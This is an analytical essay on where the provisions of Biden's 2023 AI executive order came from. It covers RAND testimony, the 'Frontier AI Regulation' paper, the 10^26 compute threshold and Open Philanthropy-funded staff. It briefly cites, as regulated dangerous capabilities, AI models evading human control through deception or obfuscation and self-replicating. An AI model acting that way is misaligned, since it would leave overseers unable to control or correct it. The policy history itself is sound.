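#### RAND's testimony in the spring

Section 4.2 resembles an earlier RAND text more closely than the one Cruz chose, Alstott's testimony. Five months before Alstott testified, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, advised another Senate subcommittee that the Defense Department should "use Defense Production Act authorities to require companies to report" large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Section 4.2(a) covers the same three things under the same Act, which Alstott's testimony does not mention.

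This match is stronger evidence of RAND's influence than most of those in the table. Many people in 2023 wanted more oversight of powerful AI, but far fewer would have thought of using a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation to make software companies report on their training runs. Still, government lawyers who wanted compulsory reports without a new statute had only a few laws to choose from, and could have chosen this one independently. I think the match is fairly strong evidence that the idea passed through RAND, but well short of proof.

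The numbers match less closely, so section 4.2 of the order was not copied from Matheny's April list. Matheny's examples were 1,000 chips for a cluster, 10²⁷ "bit operations" for a training run and 100 billion parameters for a model. The order's figures were 10²⁰ operations per second, 10²⁶ operations and "at least tens of billions" of parameters. The training figures are closer than they look, because a 16-bit operation counts as sixteen bit operations, which makes Matheny's threshold about 6 × 10²⁵. The cluster figures are far apart, at 1,000 chips in April, 10,000 in Alstott's testimony and perhaps 100,000 in the order.

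Matheny (2023) had raised a vaguer version of the idea on 8 March in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, which suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. Between March and September, RAND's public proposals grew from tracking hardware to a reporting scheme with a named statute, and then to a scheme with the same training threshold as the order. RAND seems to have worked out the idea over time, possibly in conversation with officials who were doing the same.

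Cruz's comparison also leaves out the proposals that the order did not adopt. Matheny made eight numbered recommendations in March and four in April, and Alstott made six more, for a total of eighteen in about six months. Section 4 does not address Matheny's proposals for chips that the government could throttle remotely, or for controls inside chips that would block the training of unsafe models. Other recommendations, such as watermarking and bringing private-sector experts into government, have counterparts in the order, but many others also supported them.

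Senators were already discussing some of these ideas. Before any witness spoke at Alstott's hearing, Senator Mitt Romney mentioned proposals to test new models before release and to track powerful chips (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). This suggests that Alstott was not the only source of these ideas. But Romney sat on the committee that had heard Matheny in March, and he said that senators had been receiving many briefings on AI, so his remarks may partly reflect RAND's earlier advice.

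#### The companies' voluntary commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House on the day it announced that an order was coming. They promised to have their models tested by people inside and outside their companies, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Eight more companies made the same commitments in September.

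The commitments listed dangers that testers should look for, including help with biological and similar weapons, help with cyberattacks, the effects of letting models use tools, and self-replication. Section 4.2 required companies to report test results on these four subjects, in the same order, until NIST had written its guidance. It left out the last item on the companies' list, societal risks such as bias. Alstott's testimony contains no comparable list, so the commitments are a much more likely source of this clause.

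The order did not require independent assessment, so some outside testing that the companies had promised in July remained voluntary. Alstott's proposal for sharing safety problems was not new by September, but a safe harbour would have given companies legal protection that the July commitments could not.

This evidence makes RAND's testimony a poor explanation for the most detailed list in section 4.2, but it doesn't rule out donors' influence on the clause. Officials and companies had also taken advice on the commitments, and ARC Evals had been testing models for self-replication before July.

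#### Cloud customers and gene synthesis

The rules on cloud customers have an older source, Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's order borrowed the 2021 order's definitions of cloud services and extended the checks to foreign companies that resell those services. Its list of records that resellers would have to keep, such as payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, also closely follows the 2021 text.

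In his message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*), Biden presented these clauses as "additional" record-keeping and reporting requirements under a national emergency dating from 2015. The special report on foreigners who train large AI models was new. Matheny had made a similar proposal in April, suggesting that defence contracts require cloud providers to screen all customers before letting them train such models. RAND may therefore have contributed the idea of basing a requirement on the training of large models, while the underlying system of record-keeping and reporting came from Trump's order.

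The Department of Health and Human Services had issued voluntary guidance on gene synthesis in 2010, recommending that companies screen their customers and any ordered DNA of 200 base pairs or more. A revised version, published in October 2023, a few weeks after Alstott testified, recommended that companies lower the threshold to 50 nucleotides by October 2026. Officials were therefore almost certainly already discussing the figure of 50 when Alstott used it. Biden's order told the science office to build on "existing United States Government guidance", so most of section 4.4(b) can be explained without RAND's testimony. The main addition was the condition on research grants, which Alstott had not proposed.

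### RAND's part in the drafting

Judging by the texts alone, RAND plausibly influenced the reporting scheme in section 4.2(a), but the case that it influenced most of the rest of the order is weak. Evidence about who wrote the drafts can strengthen the case for RAND's influence, because it bears on whether RAND's ideas reached the drafters.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. One of those staff was RAND's "senior information scientist", the title under which Alstott had testified. Cruz added that Matheny had "openly admitted" days before the signing that RAND had helped with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

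The two accounts agree that RAND had a role but differ over how much it did. RAND had good reason to play down its role, since it presents itself as nonpartisan and the order had become a partisan issue. Its own account, that it advised the White House on parts of the order before Biden signed it, is therefore a safe minimum, and Politico's is a possible maximum. Cruz's letter is not a third source, because he relied on Politico for the drafts.

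RAND agrees that it sent recommendations. That alone makes it less likely that Matheny's April proposal resembles section 4.2(a) because RAND and the White House arrived at the same idea separately, or because both took it from somebody else. If Politico is right about the drafts, those explanations are much less likely for section 4, where the closest matches are.

But a draft from RAND would not establish that the idea in it was RAND's. Officials might have decided on compulsory reports and then asked RAND for suitable wording and thresholds. In that case RAND would have influenced what the order said but had little effect on whether companies had to report at all. RAND manages four federally funded research centres, and helping officials work out the details of a policy is a large part of its normal business.

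Dated documents could show whether the reporting scheme came from RAND. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, Cruz asked RAND for a list of its meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023, and for all documents and research it had given the government since January 2021. If an early White House outline lacked the scheme and a later RAND draft contained it, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that RAND was the source. If the outline already had the scheme, RAND's contribution would be limited to the scheme's details.

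Any such finding would be about RAND and would not by itself show that its donors influenced the order. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology and national security at the White House before they joined RAND, and might have given the same advice without Open Philanthropy's grants.

### How much of the order is at stake

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Sections 4.2 and 4.4(b), which contain all the matches in the table, take up about three and a half of those pages, or a tenth. They also contain about ten of the order's more than 100 actions, a similar share. The reporting duties for models and clusters, where RAND's claim is strongest, take up less than one page.

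But most of the order instructed federal agencies, while section 4.2 put duties directly on private companies. Someone who cares mainly about frontier AI could reasonably consider that one page the most important part of the order, though it would hold little interest for someone concerned with housing discrimination.

Much of the remaining nine-tenths follows the concerns of other groups. Section 5 deals with visas for skilled workers, support for small businesses and competition in the semiconductor industry. In section 6, Biden told the Labor Department to consult unions and workers on principles for how employers use AI. Section 7 covers predictive policing, tenant screening and bias in hiring, all of which civil-rights groups had campaigned on for years. Section 9 includes a review of the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers, a long-standing concern of privacy advocates.

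The order names its sources for some of these provisions, which is better evidence of origin than any available for RAND. Section 5.2 set up a trial of a national computing resource for researchers "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force", which Congress had created to plan the resource. In section 10.1, Biden told the budget office to set minimum safeguards for the government's own use of AI, including practices "derived from" the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The order does not name any outside adviser as a source for section 4.2.

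The *Blueprint* is also a useful check on Cruz's method. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. Biden's order has provisions on all five, so it captures every one of them by the standard that Cruz applied to RAND.

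## Following an idea: frontier AI and compute thresholds

Alstott and the drafters of Biden's order both set the threshold for powerful models at 10²⁶ training operations. A paper published in July 2023 had already given that number and described the kind of model it should cover. Employees of AI companies wrote the paper with researchers from institutes that safety funders supported. The dates of the documents show who could have taken an idea from whom, but usually not whether they did.

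### The first proposals to regulate "frontier AI"

The earliest dated policy text to treat frontier models as a category for regulation appears to be *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a blog post of 17 April 2023 by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser (2023) suggested that the government control the export of "frontier AI models" and require a licence to develop them. He defined them as models with highly general capabilities over some threshold or, more simply, as models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as the amount $1 billion could buy at the time.

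Muehlhauser presented the list as his own opinion, not Open Philanthropy's, and disclosed that he sat unpaid on Anthropic's board. He also wrote that none of the ideas were original to him and that experts had begun to draft details for most of them. His post is therefore a good record of what people around the largest safety funder were discussing that spring, but it doesn't show who first proposed the ideas.

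Four of Alstott's six recommendations in September closely match items on Muehlhauser's list: tracking large clusters, securing models against theft, independent evaluation, and a safe harbour for cooperation on safety. So these ideas were circulating among safety funders five months before Alstott testified. But the order would have disappointed Muehlhauser by creating no licences for models or clusters and by setting up a trial of a national computing resource for researchers. He guessed that such a resource would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerous models.

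*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, a much more detailed plan, was also circulating. It is unsigned and undated but probably comes from the same spring, since it calls a federal consultation of April 2023 "recent". It proposed requiring licences for assembling more than about 1,000 advanced chips, for training runs above 10²⁷ "bit operations", and for releasing the resulting models. Models with over 100 billion parameters might need a review before release. The plan cited a section of the Defense Production Act as a basis for compulsory reporting and called this use of it "novel, though credible".

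Matheny's April testimony for RAND gave the same three numbers and the same statute. Bit operations are an unusual unit, and two people are unlikely to have independently chosen both that unit and the other two figures. The two texts almost certainly share a source, which may have been RAND itself. In August, Matheny also called for the plan's three steps, oversight of hardware, training and deployment, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the scheme in nearly the same words as the unsigned plan.

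### Companies and funded researchers write together

The best-known statement of the idea is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It gave three reasons for treating these models separately: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and copies can spread quickly. Rules that applied only to finished products would therefore come too late.

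"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Biden's executive order adopted much of the reporting proposal but none of the licensing.

The paper has 24 authors. Eight listed an AI company among their employers: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft, and one the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian developer. A ninth worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Another eight belonged to institutes that had received money from safety funders such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The institutes were GovAI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Convergence Analysis. The other authors came from universities,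 other non-profits and the law firm Akin Gump.

Three of the six lead authors worked for companies and three for institutes, though Jade Leung of OpenAI had earlier helped to found GovAI. The authors thanked Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Muehlhauser for feedback. They noted that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

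This mixture makes it hard to credit the paper to donors or to companies alone. OpenAI's policy staff might well have published something similar without the grants, though probably with less outside criticism and less credibility. If the companies had not taken part, the institutes would have lacked colleagues who knew how developers train these models. The paper looks like a joint product, and calling it simply an industry document or a donors' document leaves out a third of its authors.

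#### How the paper reached the White House

Several of these people were advising the White House directly that month. The White House science office had asked for public comments on national AI priorities. GovAI responded with *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, asking for specific regulation of frontier models and more visibility into their development. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) sent comments from CNAS on 20 July, the day before the White House announced that it was preparing an order. Tim Fist was also an author of the July paper. The idea had therefore reached officials in time to influence the order.

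The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is stronger evidence. Anderljung and his co-authors gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order lists all of these except disinformation, in the same sequence, and its last item is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

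Drafters could have taken the first two items from the voluntary commitments companies made in July, but those commitments had no item about deception. The phrase about deception is distinctive enough that coincidence is unlikely, so a drafter probably took it from the paper, one of its authors, or another text with the same origin. The match is closer than any in Cruz's comparison with RAND, and it concerns the clause that determined which models the order covered. But nobody outside the group knows which of the 24 authors wrote the phrase, or whether a company or a foundation was paying that person.

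#### The word spreads, mostly in Britain

On 26 July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. In September, the British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It then published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* and used the word "frontier" throughout the Bletchley summit. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites *Emerging Processes* alongside Anderljung's paper.

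British officials could have picked up the word "frontier" from the researchers or from the companies, since both were using it by the end of July and had access to ministers. American drafters seem to have borrowed the definition but called the category something else. The EU had its own term, general-purpose AI, which Anderljung and his colleagues deliberately avoided so that readers would not confuse the two. A search for "frontier" would therefore suggest that influence was greatest in London and miss the closest textual match, which is in Washington.

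### Why regulators count training operations

A government that wants to check dangerous models before release must choose which models to check before anyone knows what they can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the best available first filter. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in 2023, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 A100s running for a year.

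Developers plan a model's training compute carefully because it largely determines the cost, so they can report it before training starts. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Training compute also tends to rise with ability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which more training compute makes a model better at predicting text. This usually makes the model better at other tasks too, although particular abilities are much harder to forecast.

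High cost also keeps the number of regulated firms small. Anderljung and his co-authors estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone, so a university laboratory or a start-up with a modest budget would know immediately that the rules did not apply to it. At the same prices, Muehlhauser's $1 billion would have bought roughly 10²⁷ operations.

These arguments depended on public data about how much computing power developers were using. Much of that data came from Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded. It found that training compute for leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Anderljung and his co-authors also used its estimates to work out the cost of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI never proposed a threshold, but its work made it easier for officials and outside researchers, who didn't have the companies' own figures,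 to choose a sensible one.

Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then use tests of a model's abilities to decide what safeguards it needs. Like other supporters of thresholds, they don't claim that thresholds measure danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls a threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Heim, who had moved to RAND by then, co-wrote that paper.

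### Where 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ came from

| Date in 2023 | Text | Training threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Muehlhauser's list | What $1 billion could buy, as an example |
| April | Matheny's testimony (also in the unsigned plan) | 10²⁷ bit operations, or about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues | 10²⁶, as an example |
| 19 September | Alstott's testimony | 10²⁶ |
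| 30 October | Biden's order | 10²⁶, until Commerce set its own criteria |
| 9 December | Deal on the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ |

The paper by Anderljung and his co-authors is the earliest dated source traced here for 10²⁶ as a regulatory threshold. They mentioned the number twice, once as a possible trigger and once as a level below which models could be exempt, but made no definite recommendation. They also suggested that the threshold might have to fall over time, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power.

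The record does not show whether the order's drafters took the number from this paper, from RAND, from a company or from their own calculations. They might easily have reached it on their own. The largest known training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who wanted a round number just above the existing models would have picked 10²⁶, because a threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered several of them and one of 10²⁷ would have covered none for years. The shared number is therefore weak evidence that the drafters drew on the paper, much weaker than the shared phrase about deception.

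It is also unclear who first proposed 10²⁵ for the EU. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the figure entered the negotiations, as a response to the trend towards a few very large models, but don't say who proposed it. The Europeans plainly didn't copy the American figure, but they may have taken the general method from the same research. The place to look for evidence of that is the negotiations themselves.

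#### A tenfold gap is about twenty months

The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, but a frontier developer would cross the two less than two years apart if training compute grows four- or fivefold a year. Tenfold growth takes about 1.7 years at the fourfold rate (log 10 ÷ log 4) and about 1.4 years at the fivefold rate.

Even so, the gap mattered a great deal at the end of 2023, when the EU's threshold covered a handful of existing models and the American one covered none. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) give later counts, both based on Epoch AI's data.

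| Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |

Both numbers will have risen considerably since April 2025. At the end of 2024, no known model had crossed the order's general threshold, and Trump revoked the order three weeks later. So while the order was in force, the duty that safety advocates cared about most may never have applied to a publicly available model. But it covered models that companies were still training or planning to train, and some companies were surely preparing larger models in 2024.

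A fixed compute threshold also gradually comes to cover more than a few firms. Kumar and Manning, who did this work at GovAI, compared it with a threshold that moves to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The moving threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is much closer to what the original advocates intended.

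### What a study of the community can show

The same people appear repeatedly in this history. Muehlhauser published his list and then commented on the July paper. Heim also commented on it, and later defended compute thresholds at GovAI and RAND. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied this wider community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024).

They analysed four of the ways the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The four activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might discover the subject through a reading group, follow the community's career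 advice into an AI company, and then write research that other members discuss on the forums. Members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, which "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI", according to the summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

That finding is about access, and the July paper fits it well. The finding explains how a grant-maker, company employees and think-tank researchers could be working on the same proposal within months of ChatGPT's release. It also makes it more likely that an official looking for an expert on frontier models in 2023 would have met someone from this community.

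But Ahmed and her colleagues did not trace a clause of any law back to the forums, and they deliberately did not study other communities. A study of competition lawyers or civil-rights groups would probably also find shared values, friendly conferences and former colleagues in government. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether this community's access was unusual. Access also only gives people a chance to persuade. Muehlhauser and his colleagues plainly had access, and licensing still failed.

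Ahmed is openly critical of the community, and the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes it as sustained by an urgency that the community itself reproduces. That is a reason to read her interpretations carefully, but the forums and prizes she describes are public, so anyone can check her account of them. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the community's political influence in a Senate roadmap that had a section on guarding against AI risks. However, this kind of evidence can support little more than the claim in his title, that the community exists but its impact is uncertain.

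### Did the category serve the large companies?

Critics have argued that frontier regulation would suit the companies that helped to design it. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, warned in 2023 that it would centralise power. If developers needed a licence, the few firms that could afford the process would face less competition, especially from open-source models. Others objected that the category of frontier AI directed attention to speculative threats to national security. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, argued more broadly that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can say in print.

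The July paper gives these critics some support. It said that no model then in use appeared to have the dangerous capabilities it described. Company employees had therefore helped define a category that contained none of their employers' current products, whereas a rule about copyright or discrimination would have affected those products immediately.

Defenders can reply that a high threshold puts the burden on the richest developers and spares everyone else. Anderljung and his co-authors also warned that licences could concentrate power and that rules built on company expertise could favour industry. They called for urgent action on the harms of existing systems and had asked Howard for comments. Companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not have let their staff propose a supervisory authority that could punish them.

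The critics' prediction about licensing was never tested, because none of the four decisions of 2023 required a licence for frontier models. The reporting duty in Biden's order was too light to keep competitors out. The complaint about timing is stronger, since the companies could support the American threshold in 2023 with almost no immediate burden. That doesn't show that they chose the threshold for this reason, because anyone who mainly feared future models, as the safety funders did, would have set it at the same level.

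The more technical criticism came from Sara Hooker of Cohere's research lab, one of the 24 authors. Her 2024 paper argued against relying on compute thresholds because many improvements in ability add nothing to training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which serve as a first filter and so can be crude. Pistillo and Villalobos also back the thresholds, but their findings partly support her argument. A model trained with about 100 times less compute can perform as well if it uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold with a model as capable as one above it.

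*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of sorting models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* notes. Trump's order of June 2026 also uses the word "frontier", but officials identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of ability instead of a compute threshold, and the National Security Agency has the final say, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Ball, who worked in Trump's science office between the paper and the order, bet that the secrecy was meant to hide officials' failure to agree on anything better than 10²⁶, as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

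## Grants and careers: funded staff in and around the US government

An official had to accept the phrase about AI models using deception to evade human control into Biden's order, whoever first wrote it. Several people who worked on AI in the White House, or advised it, had come from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Cruz and other critics think donors influenced the text through these people. The dates of the grants and jobs make it possible to check at least whether the money came early enough to matter.

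### The money and the posts

The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants alongside the careers of RAND's Matheny and Alstott and of Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who worked at CSET before he joined the White House.

| Date | Money | Posts and events |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | – | Matheny heads IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services |
| 2018 | – | Congress appoints Matheny to the National Security Commission on AI |
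| January 2019 | $55 million over five years to launch CSET | Matheny is CSET's founding director |
| January 2021 | $8 million to CSET | – |
| March 2021 | – | Matheny joins the White House, and later brings in Buchanan from CSET |
| August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years to CSET | – |
| 2022 | Almost $3 million for Horizon's first fellows | Matheny leaves the White House in June and takes over RAND in July |
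| April 2023 | $5.5 million to RAND | Matheny proposes compulsory reporting to a Senate subcommittee |
| September 2023 | – | Alstott, by now at RAND after a White House post, testifies to the Senate |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million to RAND | Biden signs the order on 30 October |
| 2023 (whole year) | $11.8 million to Horizon | – |

The same grant can appear under Open Philanthropy or under Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists CSET's launch grant of $55 million. Good Ventures later added $8 million for general support, and then the $38.9 million listed in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.9 million, a little more than the $97 million reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit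 shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET announced a total of more than $100 million. An article on CSET's website put the last donation at $42 million, and the Examiner may have added only that to the original $55 million.

RAND received $16 million in 2023, all of it for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. He used the April grant for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the larger grant. Donors who let the recipient choose the projects give up formal control over them, but they have little need for it if they already trust the recipient's judgement.

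Horizon's $11.8 million in 2023 came from Good Ventures, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that in 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both pass on money from clients they don't have to name, so it is harder to tell who has funded Horizon since the order than before it.

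### How the government borrows outside staff

Buchanan entered the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, non-profits and other governments. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, sets out the procedure in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*:

1. An agency decides that it needs somebody. Its managers are supposed to start the process, not the person who wants the job. If the outside employer is a non-profit, an agency must first certify that it is eligible, and other agencies can rely on that certificate.
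2. The agency and the employer sign a written agreement that covers duties, supervision and pay. The employee must consent and must have worked for the employer for at least 90 days. OPM does not approve the agreement or receive a copy.
3. The two organisations negotiate who pays. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that whoever benefits most should pay the larger share.
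4. The person goes to work at the agency, either as a temporary federal appointee or on "detail", which means still belonging to the outside employer for most purposes. Both kinds of assignee can lead projects and hand out work, but they cannot rate or discipline federal staff.
5. The assignment ends within two years unless the agency extends it for up to two more.

Federal conflict-of-interest law applies throughout, so assignees may not take part in a matter in which their outside employer has a financial interest. Critics worry about the employer's funders, whose interests OPM's list of these rules does not mention. Someone from CSET would presumably have had to stay out of a decision about a federal grant to Georgetown, but could have worked on rules for a company in which CSET's main donor had invested.

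Such assignments are common. *Governing by Assignment*, a study by Stanford legal scholars (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), found that assignees filled about one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022. Under Biden, even the interim head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division was an assignee. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, 18 of them from employers other than universities. The office had four assignees in 2020, under Trump, though that figure is from a single date and would be lower than a nineteen-month total in any case. Cui and colleagues attribute the growth to the government's difficulty in hiring scientists through ordinary channels. They favor keeping the practice but supervising assignees in senior posts more closely.

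Such an assignment is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual. A stronger conclusion requires knowing who paid for it and what the official did.

### Buchanan's assignment

The best evidence on both points comes from records that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law and reported on in April 2026. Buchanan was directing CSET's CyberAI project when Matheny hired him under the personnel act and assigned him to help the administration shape its AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

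Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers bore the cost of his White House work. Open Philanthropy had paid for almost all of CSET, his previous employer, but it did not cover his salary while he served the president. His is the one case where the accounts are public, and it does not match critics' frequent description of the personnel act as a way for donors to pay officials.

The Examiner reported no instruction from a donor to either man, and conceded that their ties to CSET do not mean the think tank or its funders dictated their opinions. The lack of a reported instruction is weak evidence that none was given, because personnel paperwork records duties and pay and is an unlikely place to find a donor's request. White House emails and meeting records would be a much better test.

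Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had strictly followed the law and the ethics rules, and had answered only to Biden and Biden's senior aides. He added that Congress passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it for AI experts. Most officials in his position would say something similar whether or not a donor had pressured them, so the payment records are stronger evidence than his denial.

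The Examiner focused mainly on a different policy, the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The news site Semafor had called Buchanan one of their key architects. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered the administration, and in 2025 Anthropic wrote to Trump's government urging it to keep the controls. But that was years after Buchanan took the job, and many people who wanted to contain China supported the controls without any interest in AI safety.

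Buchanan stayed on after Matheny left and was the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order, so his career has the closest connection of the three to the decision. He could accept or reject advice from RAND and everyone else, but the Examiner's account of the documents does not cover what he did with it.

### The Horizon fellowships

Horizon places people in much more junior roles, usually near the start of a policy career. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot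 said he kept pay close to government levels to avoid attracting people who would leave public service afterwards.

The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. Zwetsloot's examples include auditing AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and a government programme that sent out free Covid tests. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence a specific policy.

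Horizon's fellows do work on contested policy, however. The Washington Examiner noted that Horizon credited a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls" in its profile of her. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

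Even if Horizon's hosts have complete control over their fellows, Open Philanthropy influenced which subjects those offices got help with. It had made AI and biological risks two of its priorities, and it paid to put specialists in those fields into government. A senator's office that has a free AI specialist but no free housing specialist will probably spend more time on AI, even if no one tells the fellow what to think.

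### The objections of October 2023

Politico reported on the fellows on 13 October 2023, seventeen days before Biden signed the order. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, brought the story to a wider audience. According to the newsletter, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Others worked at the departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State.

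Lazzaro objected that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. The word is too strong, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and Horizon names its fellows on its website. But a lobbyist or a voter who met one of these fellows in a Senate office might well have taken them for ordinary staff. As Cruz complained in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), agencies also need not report their assignments under the personnel act to OPM, so there is no central list of who is on loan from whom.

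Critics also feared that fellows from this network would draw Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that the licensing favoured by Open Philanthropy's network would entrench a few large firms. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write AI laws.

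Zwetsloot replied that he had run the fellowship independently from the beginning and that Horizon did not give fellows policy positions. He added that former employees of AI companies could be quite critical of those companies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to both organizations. But Levine and Zwetsloot agree that the fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, before Horizon existed as a legal entity, and the evidence that it was independent for the first class is largely their own word.

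The critics have a reasonable case that Congress should make funded fellows easier to identify. But the coverage explains the executive order poorly, because most of the fellows it named worked for Congress, which did not write the order. Lazzaro attributed the congressional placements to the personnel act, but OPM describes the act as a programme for federal agencies, so fellows in Senate offices probably serve under Congress's own rules instead.

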